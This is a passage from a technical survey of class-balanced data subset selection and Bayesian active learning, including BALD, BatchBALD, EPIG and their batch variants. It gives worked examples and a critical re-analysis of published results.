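| Path-MNIST, VAT+EM | 81.5 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Organ-MNIST, labelled only | 60.6 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Organ-MNIST, VAT+EM | 72.7 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Averaged over all eight training methods, FLQMI scored 8.6 points higher than random selection on Path-MNIST and 3.6 points higher on Organ-MNIST. It beat BADGE by 2.1 and 3.2 points. GCMI lost to BADGE on Organ-MNIST in four of the eight cases, once by almost six points, although Kothawade and colleagues write that the SMI functions outperform existing methods throughout. Semi-supervised learning made more difference than selection. VAT+EM improved random selection by 12 points on both datasets, and it reduced FLQMI's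 lead over random selection from 9.1 points to 4.0 on Path-MNIST and from 5.0 to 2.9 on Organ-MNIST.

### Why hypothesised labels hurt rare classes most

Both SIMILAR and BASIL compare query images, whose labels are known, with pool images, whose labels the model predicts. A model trained on unbalanced data tends to predict the frequent class, so its predictions are least reliable for the rare-class images these methods are meant to find.

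Suppose a classifier with one rare and one frequent class assigns the rare class a probability of 0.3 for each of two images that both belong to it. One image is a query with its true label, so its error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the label, is (0.3 − 1, 0.7 − 0) = (−0.7, 0.7). The other is in the pool, and its hypothesised label is the frequent class, so its error vector is (0.3 − 0, 0.7 − 1) = (0.3, −0.3). The inner product of the two vectors is −0.42, and their cosine is −1. With the correct label, the inner product would have been +0.98 and the cosine +1. Gradient similarity multiplies the similarity of the error vectors by the similarity of the features, so with the wrong label, the pool image's score falls as its features become more similar to the query's.

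With more than two classes the result is less extreme, but a wrong hypothesised label still turns two positive terms of the inner product negative. SMI on these gradients therefore mostly finds rare images that the model already recognises. If the model recognises 90 of the 300 images in a rare class, the other 210 are hard to find until retraining improves it. Kothawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does less well in early rounds and suggest using self-supervised features, which do not depend on the classifier.

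BASIL's random first round is another problem because it can miss rare classes entirely. On Path-MNIST, each of the four rare classes makes up just under 1% of the pool. A first round of 90 images has a 42% chance of missing a given rare class and an almost 90% chance of missing at least one of the four. SMI is zero for every subset when the query set is empty, so a missing class's share of the next budget would go to arbitrary images. Starting with a few known examples per class, as in SIMILAR, would avoid this.

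### Balance as a constraint

Class balance can also be a constraint on the subset, whatever score it maximises. *Less is more* (Ramalingam, Glasner and colleagues, 2021) divides the pool into classes using the predictions of a model trained on a random 10% of the data, and caps the number of selected examples from class i at k_i. The subsets within these caps form a partition matroid, and the greedy algorithm still has an approximation guarantee under this constraint. At each step it takes the example with the largest gain among those whose class is still below its cap.

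With p matroid constraints, greedy selection is guaranteed at least 1/(p + 1) of the best score, which is lower than 63%. For class caps alone, the guarantee is half, and greedy selection can lose nearly that much. Suppose each of two classes may contribute one example. In class 1, example a covers concept X and slightly more, for a score of 1.01, and example b covers concept Y, for a score of 1. Class 2 has only example c, which covers X and scores 1. The greedy algorithm picks a, which fills class 1, and then c adds nothing, so the total is 1.01. Choosing b and c would have given 2.

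Ramalingam and colleagues use a second matroid to cap the number of examples near each decision boundary, meaning examples with the same top two predicted classes. This lowers the guarantee to a third of the optimum. Their objective is a sum of terms that reward uncertain examples and penalise similar pairs and triples. Adding both sets of caps improved accuracy by 0.61 points on average on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are balanced, and by 2.83 points on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version whose most common class is 100 times as frequent as its rarest.

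Both the caps and BASIL depend on predicted labels, but a wrong prediction is less harmful with the caps. If the model assigns an image from a rare class to a frequent one, the image counts towards the frequent class's cap but can still be selected, particularly as the model is often uncertain about such images. In BASIL, the same image has a low score for its true class. However, caps on predicted classes do not ensure balance among the true classes.

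Caps can also leave part of the budget unused when rare classes have too few examples. Ramalingam and colleagues set each cap to the budget divided by the number of classes. For the Path-MNIST pool, a budget of 13,000 images, or half the pool, gives a cap of 1,444 per class. The five frequent types reach the cap, but the four rare types have only 250 images each, so the subset ends at 8,220 images. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes a simple fix, dividing the shortfall among the remaining classes until the budget is full. Here the frequent types would get 2,400 images each.

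### How large should each quota be?

*Improving Model Classification by Optimizing the Training Dataset* (2025) says that most methods for selecting a subset of labelled data keep the full set's class proportions, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this choice. Changing the proportions preserves the usual approximation guarantees but can greatly change the trained classifier's performance.

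Equal quotas are not always the best choice. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that equal quotas did worse than quotas that varied by class, for every method and pruning rate tested. It proposes setting each class's quota according to its difficulty. *DRoP* (2024) keeps more data from the classes on which a model trained on the full dataset is least accurate, then selects at random within each class. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, its worst-class accuracy kept improving as data was removed, until only 30–40% remained. With other pruning methods, worst-class accuracy tended to peak when 80–90% remained. Random selection within well-chosen quotas is therefore a strong baseline for more elaborate methods.

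Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, adjust the quotas during training. After each epoch (one pass over the current subset) they add up the loss of the selected examples in each class, E_j, and set the class's next quota by

m_j = K × √(p_j E_j) / Σ_i √(p_i E_i),

where K is the size of the subset and p_j is the class's share of the full data. Within a class, examples with a higher loss are more likely to be selected, although the method caps each loss so that examples with wrong labels do not dominate.

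The formula comes from minimising the total error Σ p_j E_j / m_j, and is exact if the sums E_j are fixed. However, E_j is a sum over the selected examples, so it grows with m_j, and the rule is better seen as a heuristic. If the average loss in a class is the same however many examples are selected, the total error does not depend on the quotas.

If E_j is m_j times a fixed mean loss e_j, repeated use of the RCAP rule leads to quotas proportional to p_j e_j, or class size times mean loss. Suppose two classes have 900 and 100 images with mean losses of 0.5 and 2, and the subset has 200 images. If the initial E_j are summed over all the data, the first quotas are 164 and 36, and later ones approach 138 and 62. Proportional quotas would be 180 and 20, and equal ones 100 and 100. RCAP therefore gives more weight to classes with high mean loss, and a rare class benefits only as long as its mean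 loss stays high.

Hassan and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, three of them unbalanced, and report better worst-group accuracy than seven other methods at every pruning rate. On the unbalanced datasets, training on 10% of the data at a time beat training on all of it by more than a point. The average speed-up on their benchmarks was 8.7 times. The subset changes every epoch, so the model can see far more than 10% of the images over the whole run. All of those images need labels, so the method reduces computation but not annotation.

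A classifier judged by overall accuracy should be trained on classes in their natural proportions, but one judged by the average of its class accuracies should treat them equally. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) splits the error from pruning into two parts. One depends on how well the selected examples represent each class, and it shrinks as the class gets more examples. The other depends on the gap between the class shares in training and those in the target, and class weights in the training loss can remove it. Quotas can therefore ensure that each class has enough examples, and weights can set how much each class counts.

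*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) combines the two in this way and argues for equal allocation when the event of interest is rare. Each selected row has a weight equal to the size of its class divided by the number of rows selected from that class. The credit-card data that Mak and colleagues used has about 500 frauds among 284,807 transactions. A 1% subset with proportional quotas would contain about 5 frauds, which the paper's minimum of 25 per class would raise to 25, each with a weight of 20. Equal quotas would include all 500 frauds, each with a weight of 1, and 1,424 genuine transactions, each with a weight of about 200. The second subset has fewer rows but 20 times as many frauds.

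Quotas cannot make up for discarding most of a long-tailed dataset. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) pruned a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many examples as its smallest. A model trained on all of this data reached 41.7% accuracy on a balanced test set. Pruning half the data lowered accuracy to 32.3%, and pruning 90% lowered it to 15.4%, even with a selector that used every label.

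Counting examples by class also ignores differences within a class. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) describes a procedure that gives each class a fixed number of images, drops the hardest ones, which are more likely to have wrong labels, and then draws from several levels of difficulty. If all known examples of a rare class come from one part of it, adding similar ones can be harmful. According to *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026), popular methods for unbalanced data fail to generalise in this situation and amplify the bias in the observed data. The paper proposes dividing the data into strata in which this bias is smaller.

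### Strata from mutual information between rows

Mak and colleagues also use strata, but only to choose which majority examples to keep. Their dataset of 272 patients has 191 without breast cancer and 81 with it. The procedure has four stages:

1. Compute the mutual information between every pair of majority rows, which makes 18,145 pairs.
2. Turn these values into distances and cluster the rows. The elbow method, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the spread much, gave four strata.
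3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, 81 rows in total. If a stratum runs out, draw the rest from the others.
4. Combine the sample with all 81 minority rows.

For the third stage they try two allocation rules from survey sampling. Let N_h be the number of rows in stratum h, S_h the standard deviation within it of the quantity to be estimated, and n the total sample. Neyman allocation takes

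n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ_l N_l S_l

rows from stratum h. It gives the most precise estimate of an overall mean for a fixed sample size, because large and varied strata deserve more of the sample. Optimal allocation adds a cost c_h per sampled row:

n_h = n × (N_h S_h / √c_h) / Σ_l (N_l S_l / √c_l).

The two rules are the same when costs are equal. Mak and colleagues name both but give no formulas. They set higher costs for larger strata so that the sample includes more from the small ones, but they do not specify the cost function or the quantity whose standard deviation they use.

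Suppose the four strata have 100, 50, 30 and 11 rows, with standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the cost of each row equals the number of rows in its stratum.

| Rule | 100 rows | 50 rows | 30 rows | 11 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42.4 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Neyman | 33.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Cost equal to stratum size | 21.3 | 15.1 | 23.4 | 21.2 |

The last rule allocates 21 rows to a stratum that has only 11, so the procedure needs a way to handle strata that run out. The rule also distorts the majority class, because the smallest stratum holds 6% of the majority rows but makes up 14% of the sample under Neyman allocation. Survey statisticians correct for this by weighting each sampled row by N_h / n_h. Mak and colleagues describe no such weights and merge the sample with the minority rows, although their stated aim is a representative sample.

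Strata reduce sampling error only if the rows in each stratum are alike in ways that matter for the estimate, so choosing the strata deserves as much care as allocating the sample among them. *Maximum-Variance-Reduction Stratification for Improved Subsampling* (2026) chooses stratification variables and intervals to reduce the variance of the estimate as much as possible. High mutual information between two rows doesn't ensure that they are alike. Mutual information treats the columns as repeated draws from one pair of variables and measures how well the values in one row predict those in the other, whether or not they are equal. If the features are all yes-or-no, a row has as much mutual information with its exact opposite as with an identical row.

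| First row | Second row | Features that agree | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 0101 | 4 of 4 | 0.69 |
| 0101 | 1010 | 0 of 4 | 0.69 |
| 0101 | 0100 | 3 of 4 | 0.22 |
| 0000 | 0000 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Two patients who differ in every feature get the same score as two identical patients, because each row determines the other. Changing a single feature lowers the score by two thirds. Two identical patients with no positive findings score zero, because a constant row has no entropy. Clustering on these scores can therefore put opposite patients in the same stratum and identical ones in different strata.

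Estimation error adds to this, because with only 15 features the estimated mutual information between two unrelated rows is too high on average. For features with five levels, the usual approximation puts the excess at 16/30, or 0.53 nats, a third of the maximum of 1.61 nats. The number of pairs is also a limit, since the majority class of the credit-card data would need about 40 billion. Mak and colleagues leave larger datasets to future work.

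### Testing the reported gains

Mak and colleagues nevertheless report large improvements over random undersampling with four classifiers. The balanced data have 162 rows, so a 20% test split has 33, and every published accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 33. The 95% intervals below are for the difference between two proportions. They were calculated with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, treating the two test sets as independent.

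| Classifier | Random, correct of 33 | Stratified, correct of 33 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18 | 28 | 30 | 8 to 49 |
| Random forest | 16 | 23 | 21 | −2 to 42 |
| XGBoost | 17 | 18 | 3 | −20 to 26 |
| Support vector machine | 20 | 24 | 12 | −10 to 33 |

Only the interval for logistic regression excludes zero, and that difference is also the largest of the four. The four classifiers share the same test rows, so their results are not independent confirmations. All the baseline scores are compatible with guessing, which would get 16 or 17 of 33 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The random undersampling may have produced an unlucky sample or split, and Mak and colleagues fixed one random seed instead of repeating the experiment.

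The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because Mak and colleagues evaluated the two methods on different test sets. They resampled the data before splitting them into training and test sets, so each method had picked the patients without cancer in its own test set. If the stratified method tends to pick patients who are easier to tell apart from those with cancer, its score rises even if its classifier is no better. Neither test set reflects the population, in which 70% of patients do not have cancer.

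A sound design would split the data first, leave the test set in its natural proportions, resample only the training data, and repeat this over many splits. It would also need stronger baselines, such as the undersampling methods listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) that choose majority examples by clustering. One of them, CentersNN, makes as many clusters in the majority class as there are minority examples and keeps the cluster centres. Comparing the four strata with clusters based on ordinary distances between patients would show whether mutual information contributes anything.

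### Support points

The second method of Mak and colleagues does not use mutual information. It looks for a small set of points, called support points, whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the majority class. The measure of closeness is the energy distance between two distributions F and G,

E(F, G) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from G. The first term is small when the selected points are close to the data. The last term rewards selected points for being far apart.

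The energy distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it is positive for distributions that differ but have the same average. Suppose half the majority class has the value 0 and half has the value 10. Selecting the points 0 and 10 gives an energy distance of 2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0. Selecting 5 twice gives 2 × 5 − 5 − 0 = 5, although the average matches that of the class. Selecting 0 twice also gives 5.

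Mak and colleagues applied this to the credit-card data. Computing all pairwise distances would have needed more than 600 gigabytes of memory, so they first grouped the genuine transactions into 50 clusters and drew 5,000 in proportion to cluster size. They then moved random starting points by gradient descent for 2,000 steps and replaced each with the nearest real transaction.

| Classifier | Random undersampling | Support points |
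|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.940 |
| Random forest | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| XGBoost | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Support vector machine | 0.926 | 0.933 |

The scores are consistent with a test set of 284 transactions, on which the difference for logistic regression is four correct answers, 267 against 263. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.7 to 5.5 percentage points. These tests, too, used resampled data. The selected points did not always resemble the majority class more closely than random ones did. One feature had a standard deviation of 0.99 in the original data, 1.44 in the support points and 0.92 in the random sample, while for another feature the support points followed the original distribution better. Mak and colleagues conclude that the two methods represent the majority class about equally well, as one would expect if a random sample of several hundred transactions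 is already a good summary.

Mak and colleagues apply mutual-information stratification to the 272 patients and support points to the credit-card data. They never combine the two methods, although Yang and Weng cite the work as doing so and as reducing data by over 80% with no loss of accuracy. The paper gives no 80% figure for data reduction, and the only 80 in its experiments is the 80–20 split between training and test data. Stratification reduced 272 rows to 162, a cut of 40%. The support-points experiment removed more than 99% of the transactions, but random undersampling removed just as many and scored nearly the same.

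## Active learning: information about the model and about its predictions

Mak and colleagues' stratification needs the class of every row in advance, whereas active learning has to estimate how informative a label will be before it is known. BALD scores a label by the information it is expected to give about the model's uncertain parameters, Ω, and EPIG by the information expected about the model's predictions on target inputs.

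### Disagreement between plausible models

For the label Y of an input x, given the data D collected so far, Lindley's measure of an experiment's value is H(Ω | D) minus the average of H(Ω | D, x, Y) over the possible labels. These entropies are very hard to compute for a neural network with millions of parameters. But mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also

BALD(x) = H(Y | x, D) − E_Ω[ H(Y | x, Ω) ].

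Both terms are now entropies of a label, which has only a few possible values. The first is the entropy of the model's average prediction over the plausible parameters. The second is the entropy of the prediction for each setting of the parameters, averaged over those settings.

Suppose the data leave two models equally likely, and each gives a probability that an image shows a cat.

| Predictions of the two models | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the two predictions | BALD |
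|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so a method based only on the uncertainty of that prediction would score the two images equally. But when both models predict 0.5, both labels are equally likely whichever model is right, so seeing the label does not help to choose between the models. When the models predict 0.9 and 0.1, a "cat" label raises the probability of the first model from 50% to 90%. The entropy over the two models then falls from 0.693 to 0.325, a drop of the same 0.368 nats.

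Most neural networks have only one setting of their weights. A common workaround is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and treats each random pass as a different plausible model. The score then depends on how well those passes represent the uncertainty that remains after training.

### Scoring a whole batch

BALD was designed to select one input at a time, with the model retrained after each new label. Retraining a deep network after every label is slow, and so is calling a medical specialist back to label each scan. Early applications to deep networks therefore selected the b inputs with the highest scores in each round.

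This can waste much of the batch. Suppose a model has two unrelated settings, each with two equally likely values. The predicted probability for image a is 0.9 under one value of the first setting and 0.1 under the other. Image a′ is a near-copy of a with the same predictions. The predicted probability for image c is 0.8 under one value of the second setting and 0.2 under the other, which gives c a BALD score of 0.193.

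| Batch | Sum of BALD scores | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| a and a′ | 0.736 | 0.514 |
| a and c | 0.561 | 0.561 |

Choosing the two images with the highest scores selects a and a′. Both images concern only the first setting, and the sum of their scores exceeds the total uncertainty about that setting, 0.693 nats. The sum is too high because it counts the information shared by the two labels twice.

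Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replace the sum with the information that all the labels carry together,

I(Ω; Y₁, …, Y_b | x₁, …, x_b, D) = H(Y₁, …, Y_b | x₁, …, x_b, D) − Σ_i E_Ω[ H(Y_i | x_i, Ω) ].

The last term is a simple sum because the model treats labels as independent once the parameters are known. The same assumption makes the score submodular. Adding an input to a batch A raises the score by H(Y | Y_A) − E_Ω[H(Y | Ω)]. Only the first term depends on A, and it never increases as A grows, so the greedy algorithm has its usual 63% guarantee.

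The joint entropy takes the most computation. With c classes, a batch of b labels has c^b possible outcomes, which is ten billion for ten images and ten classes. Kirsch and colleagues enumerate all of them for roughly the first four images in a batch and sample 10,000 outcomes after that. With 100 dropout samples, their complexity formula still gives about 100 million operations per pool image for a batch of ten, against 110 for BALD, ignoring constant factors. The estimate also cannot exceed ln s nats for s equally weighted parameter samples, because a batch can at most identify which sample is right. With ten samples, the limit is 2.3 nats, however large the batch.

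Kirsch and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and acquired ten more per round. The table gives the median number of labels needed over six runs, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Method | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | 90 (70–110) | 200 (190–230) |
| BALD, top ten | 120 (120–170) | 250 (250 to over 300) |

BatchBALD with batches of ten was nearly as accurate as acquiring one label at a time. BALD's accuracy dropped substantially as the batch grew from one image to 40. The gap between the two methods was relatively smaller on CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs, where a pretrained network needed 1,170 labels with BatchBALD and 1,330 with BALD to reach 59% accuracy.

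BALD did worse than random selection when Kirsch and colleagues put three slightly noisy copies of every MNIST image in the pool, and adding more copies made it worse still. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD failed to beat random selection even with batches of five. BatchBALD beat both BALD and random selection on both datasets, and on EMNIST it acquired a more even mix of classes.

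Joint scoring does not always remove duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Power and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional problem in which the best BatchBALD pair is the same input twice. Similarly, if the predictions for c in the earlier example are 0.75 and 0.25, c adds 0.131 nats to a, less than the 0.146 added by the near-copy a′. The model treats the second label as a fresh, noisy measurement. This is reasonable if annotators err at random, but a second label from an annotator who always gives the same answer to the same image would add nothing.

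Ober and colleagues score the predicted probabilities instead of the labels. For each class, they compute the covariance of the probabilities across parameter samples, then sum the matrices' log-determinants. Two identical inputs have identical probabilities under every sample, so their determinant is zero before a small numerical correction, and the pair scores very low. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size instead of exponentially. On CIFAR-10, with five runs and batches of up to 50, the method was more accurate than BatchBALD and much faster. It was also marginally better with a batch of one, where avoiding duplicates within a batch cannot explain the difference.

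### Gaussian processes and log-determinants

For some models the joint information has a simple formula. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a similarity function, the kernel. If each label is the function's value plus independent noise of variance σ², then the information a set A of labels carries about the function is

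I(Y_A; f) = ½ ln det( I + K_A / σ² ),

where K_A is the matrix of covariances among the members of A. It is the entropy of the noisy labels minus the entropy of the noise. With unit variances, one label carries 0.347 nats. Two labels at unrelated inputs carry 0.693, and two at the same input carry 0.549. The formula contains no label values, so with a fixed kernel someone can choose the whole set before collecting a single label.

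The score also rewards isolation. An outlier unlike everything else in the pool keeps its full variance however many other labels arrive, so sooner or later it becomes the best choice. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, deal with this by maximising a different quantity, the information between the selected points and the unselected ones. The gain from adding a point y to A is

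½ ln [ Var(y | A) / Var(y | all other unselected points) ].

An outlier has the same large variance given the selected points as it has given the other unselected points, so the ratio is one and the gain is zero. Suppose the noise has unit variance, nothing has been selected yet, and a point belongs to a group of ten with identical function values. Its variance is 2, or 1.1 given the other nine, so its gain is 0.299 nats. The earlier formula gives both the outlier and the group member 0.347 nats. Krause and colleagues' objective is not monotone, since selecting nothing and selecting the whole pool both score zero. It is still submodular, and they show that greedy selection comes within a small error of the 63% guarantee when the selection is small compared with a sufficiently dense pool.

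Such criteria are also useful for Gaussian processes, because the computation needed for exact training grows with the cube of the number of examples. Zainudin, Kodagoda and Dissanayake (2012) used mutual information to select data for a robot that tracks people, keeping the informative observations of how people move and discarding the rest.

A similar log-determinant works as an approximation for other models. The Fisher information F_x measures how sharply the label of x would constrain the parameters near their current values. If a Gaussian with inverse covariance P describes the current uncertainty, labelling A gains approximately

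½ ln det( I + P⁻¹ Σ_{x∈A} F_x ).

For linear regression this is exact and equals the Gaussian-process formula. For logistic regression with a single candidate it becomes ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)v), where p is the predicted probability and v is the variance of the log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the prediction is most uncertain, but the score is still zero if v is zero, as in the example where both models predict 0.5.

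FisherSFT (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning data for language models. It treats the network's last layer as a logistic regression over the next token and greedily selects the sentences that increase the log-determinant most. Each token's contribution depends on the features, which earlier tokens shape, and on the model's predicted probabilities, but not on which token actually comes next. SPICE uses the same kind of log-determinant and penalises examples whose gradients conflict. BAIT (2021) uses the Fisher information to reduce expected prediction error instead of uncertainty about the parameters. Hu and Mussmann (2025) point out in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* that BAIT relies on large-sample approximations, which may not hold for the small labelling budgets that make active learning attractive.

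### Information about predictions

BALD counts all information about the parameters equally, including information that never affects a prediction anyone will make. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which a Gaussian process predicts a function at inputs between 0 and 1, but the labels come from the inputs M, 2M, and so on up to M². As M grows, the labels' information about the function grows without limit, while their information about its value at any input between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. With M = 10, the ten labels carry 3.47 nats about the function and at most about 10⁻⁷¹ nats about its value at any single input in that interval.

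EPIG puts the task into the score. It needs a distribution of target inputs x*, and it measures the average information between the candidate's label Y and the label Y* of a target:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*}[ I(Y; Y* | x, x*, D) ].

MacKay's original version used a fixed set of target inputs and a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues average over a distribution of inputs and estimate the score from samples of the parameters, so the method works with any model that supplies such samples. The uncertainty about Y* before the new label is added does not depend on the candidate, so maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the expected cross-entropy loss on the targets after the model is updated with the label. Both the expectation and the update use the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

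In the example with two unrelated settings, suppose that predictions on the target inputs depend only on the second setting, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 as for c. Image a has the highest BALD score, 0.368, but an EPIG of zero. Image c has an EPIG of 0.066, lower than its BALD score of 0.193 because the target's label is noisy. EPIG cannot exceed BALD, since a candidate's label affects the prediction for a target only through the parameters.

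The difference matters most for large, untidy pools. Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the pool and the test points from the same two-dimensional distribution and found that BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme points and BALD selects them. With 100,000 candidates, a budget of 50 labels and 100 repetitions, BALD was far worse than random choice and EPIG was better than both. BALD can therefore fail even when the pool matches the test distribution.

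They then ran three versions of MNIST, with 300 labels and 20 repetitions each:

- In the curated version, all ten digits were equally common in the pool and in the test.
- In the unbalanced version, each of the digits 5 to 9 was ten times as common in the pool as each of the digits 0 to 4, while the test remained balanced.
- In the redundant version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, so 80% of the pool was irrelevant. Any other digit received the label "neither".

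EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on the curated, unbalanced and redundant versions. Its lead over BALD was appreciable on the first two and by far the largest on the redundant one. EPIG also did well when it took its target inputs from the pool, so it does not need a perfect description of the task. On three smaller datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, with a random forest and a neural network as models, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in the others.

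In 2021, Kirsch and colleagues had already described two situations in which EPIG should not do better than BALD. In the first, the task depends mostly on something general, such as basic visual features, that a model can learn from almost any image. In the second, the model's design suits the task so closely that most information about its parameters helps prediction.

### EPIG in batches

A batch version of EPIG requires exponential computation, as BatchBALD does, and has one more variable, the target's label. It also loses BatchBALD's guarantee, because candidate labels are independent given the parameters but not given a target's label. Two labels can therefore be informative together but uninformative separately, as with the coin tosses. Kirsch and colleagues (2021) examined JEPIG, an alternative that measures information about the labels of many targets jointly. It equals BatchBALD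 minus the information the batch would still provide about the parameters if all the targets were already labelled. An outlier's label would be about as informative after the targets were labelled as before, so the two terms roughly cancel. MacKay had dismissed this objective because it coincides with BALD in linear regression with constant noise. With dropout networks on MNIST, JEPIG did better than EPIG.

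Hu and Mussmann avoid joint probabilities altogether. Their method, ParBaLS, fills a batch one input at a time and uses made-up labels in place of those the annotator has not yet given:

1. Draw ten sets of hypothetical labels for the pool from the current model, and make one copy of the model for each set.
2. Select the input with the highest EPIG, averaged over the ten copies.
3. Update each copy with its own hypothetical label for that input.
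4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full, then discard the hypothetical labels and send the batch to the annotator.

On average over the hypothetical labels, this gives the same choices as greedy selection with the batch version of EPIG. The repeated updating requires extra computation, but not much when the model is a logistic regression on fixed embeddings. Hu and Mussmann used such models on 11 tabular, text and image datasets with three budget settings and ten rounds of selection. For each method, the table shows how often it was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and how often it lost to its strongest rival.

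| Method | Best or tied | Losses to strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| BALD, top scores | 33% | 74% |
| BatchBALD | 51% | 65% |
| EPIG, top scores | 68% | 47% |
| ParBaLS, one set of most likely labels | 93% | 10% |
| ParBaLS, ten sets of sampled labels | 99.7% | 1% |

BatchBALD has results only for batches of ten, because its runs with batches of 20 did not finish in time. ParBaLS with batches of 20 mostly matched EPIG with one label at a time, which suggests that ParBaLS avoids most of the loss from batching. The computation EPIG needs still grows with the square of the number of classes, so Hu and Mussmann turned the image and text datasets into two-class problems.

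A tabular foundation model makes EPIG easier to compute. It learns from many artificial tables, then predicts new rows from labelled rows supplied as input, without further training. The effect of a label can be measured by adding a row with that label to the input and running the model again. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, does this for every possible label of 64 shortlisted candidates and measures the effect on up to 256 target rows. The method, EPIC, therefore needs no parameter samples or retraining.

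Frey tested EPIC on 20 datasets, with up to 100 labels chosen in batches of ten and ten repetitions. At the full budget, EPIC's average Cohen's κ (accuracy corrected for chance agreement) was 0.578, which was 0.042 above random choice and 0.030 above a rule that mixes uncertainty with diversity. EPIC beat random choice on 16 datasets and needed a median of 63% of the labels to match what random choice achieved with all of them. Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) also did better when trained on EPIC's choices, reaching 0.530, compared with 0.498 when trained on their own selections.

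The mixed rule led for the first 40 labels, and EPIC overtook it only at about 60. With few labels, the model's predictions on the targets contain little information, and so do scores that depend on them. On the eight largest datasets, with 1% of the pool labelled, the mixed rule reached 60% of the κ available from the whole pool and EPIC reached 51%. With 10% labelled, the mixed rule reached 82%, EPIC 87% and random choice 79%.

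Most of the benefit also seems to come from knowing the targets rather than from the information calculation. A simple rule takes the targets with the most uncertain predictions and labels the pool row nearest to each. It averaged 0.008 below EPIC, a difference that was not statistically significant, and took 18 seconds per run on the large datasets, compared with 145 for EPIC.

### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

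A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r is the score. Each choice is then a two-class label, so BALD applies to pairs unchanged. The 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues that introduced the name BALD covers both preferences and classification.

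Only uncertainty about the difference in scores counts. Suppose the model is very unsure how good two answers are, with a variance of 4 for each score, but the scores rise and fall together, with a covariance of 3.9. The variance of the difference is 4 + 4 − 7.8 = 0.2. If two other answers have unrelated scores with a variance of 1 each, the difference has a variance of 2. If the model expects an even split in both cases, the approximate formula for logistic regression gives 0.024 nats for the first comparison and 0.203 for the second. Selecting the answers with the most uncertain scores would therefore pick the less informative comparison. A comparison provides no information if every plausible reward model predicts an even split, although people may find such comparisons the hardest to judge.

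Redundancy is a problem here too, since many pairs concern similar prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo et al., 2024) found that plain uncertainty scores select redundant comparisons. Adding a term that spreads the selected prompts over the language model's feature space cut the number of preference labels needed by 33% to 68% on two datasets. For EPIG, the natural targets would be pairs of answers that the language model produces while it trains against the reward model. These pairs change as training proceeds, so the targets would need regular updating.

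### Why an accurate score can still pick poor labels

Researchers have disagreed about what BALD scores estimate. Many treat BALD as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that it can be a poor measure of that. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the prediction for the next toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the average entropy given the true probability is 0.5 nats, and BALD is the difference, 0.193 nats. Endless tosses would remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin always lands heads, and none if it is fair, so BALD is far off in both cases. BALD does equal the reduction in uncertainty about the coin's bias after a single toss, which is exactly 0.193 nats whether the coin lands heads or tails.

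In that paper's simulations, too, BALD was closer to the information that one more observation gives about the parameters than to the long-run reduction in predictive uncertainty. This may explain why BALD is still useful, since active learning selects labels only a few steps ahead. Predictive entropy often estimated the long-run reduction better than BALD did, but it selected worse labels.

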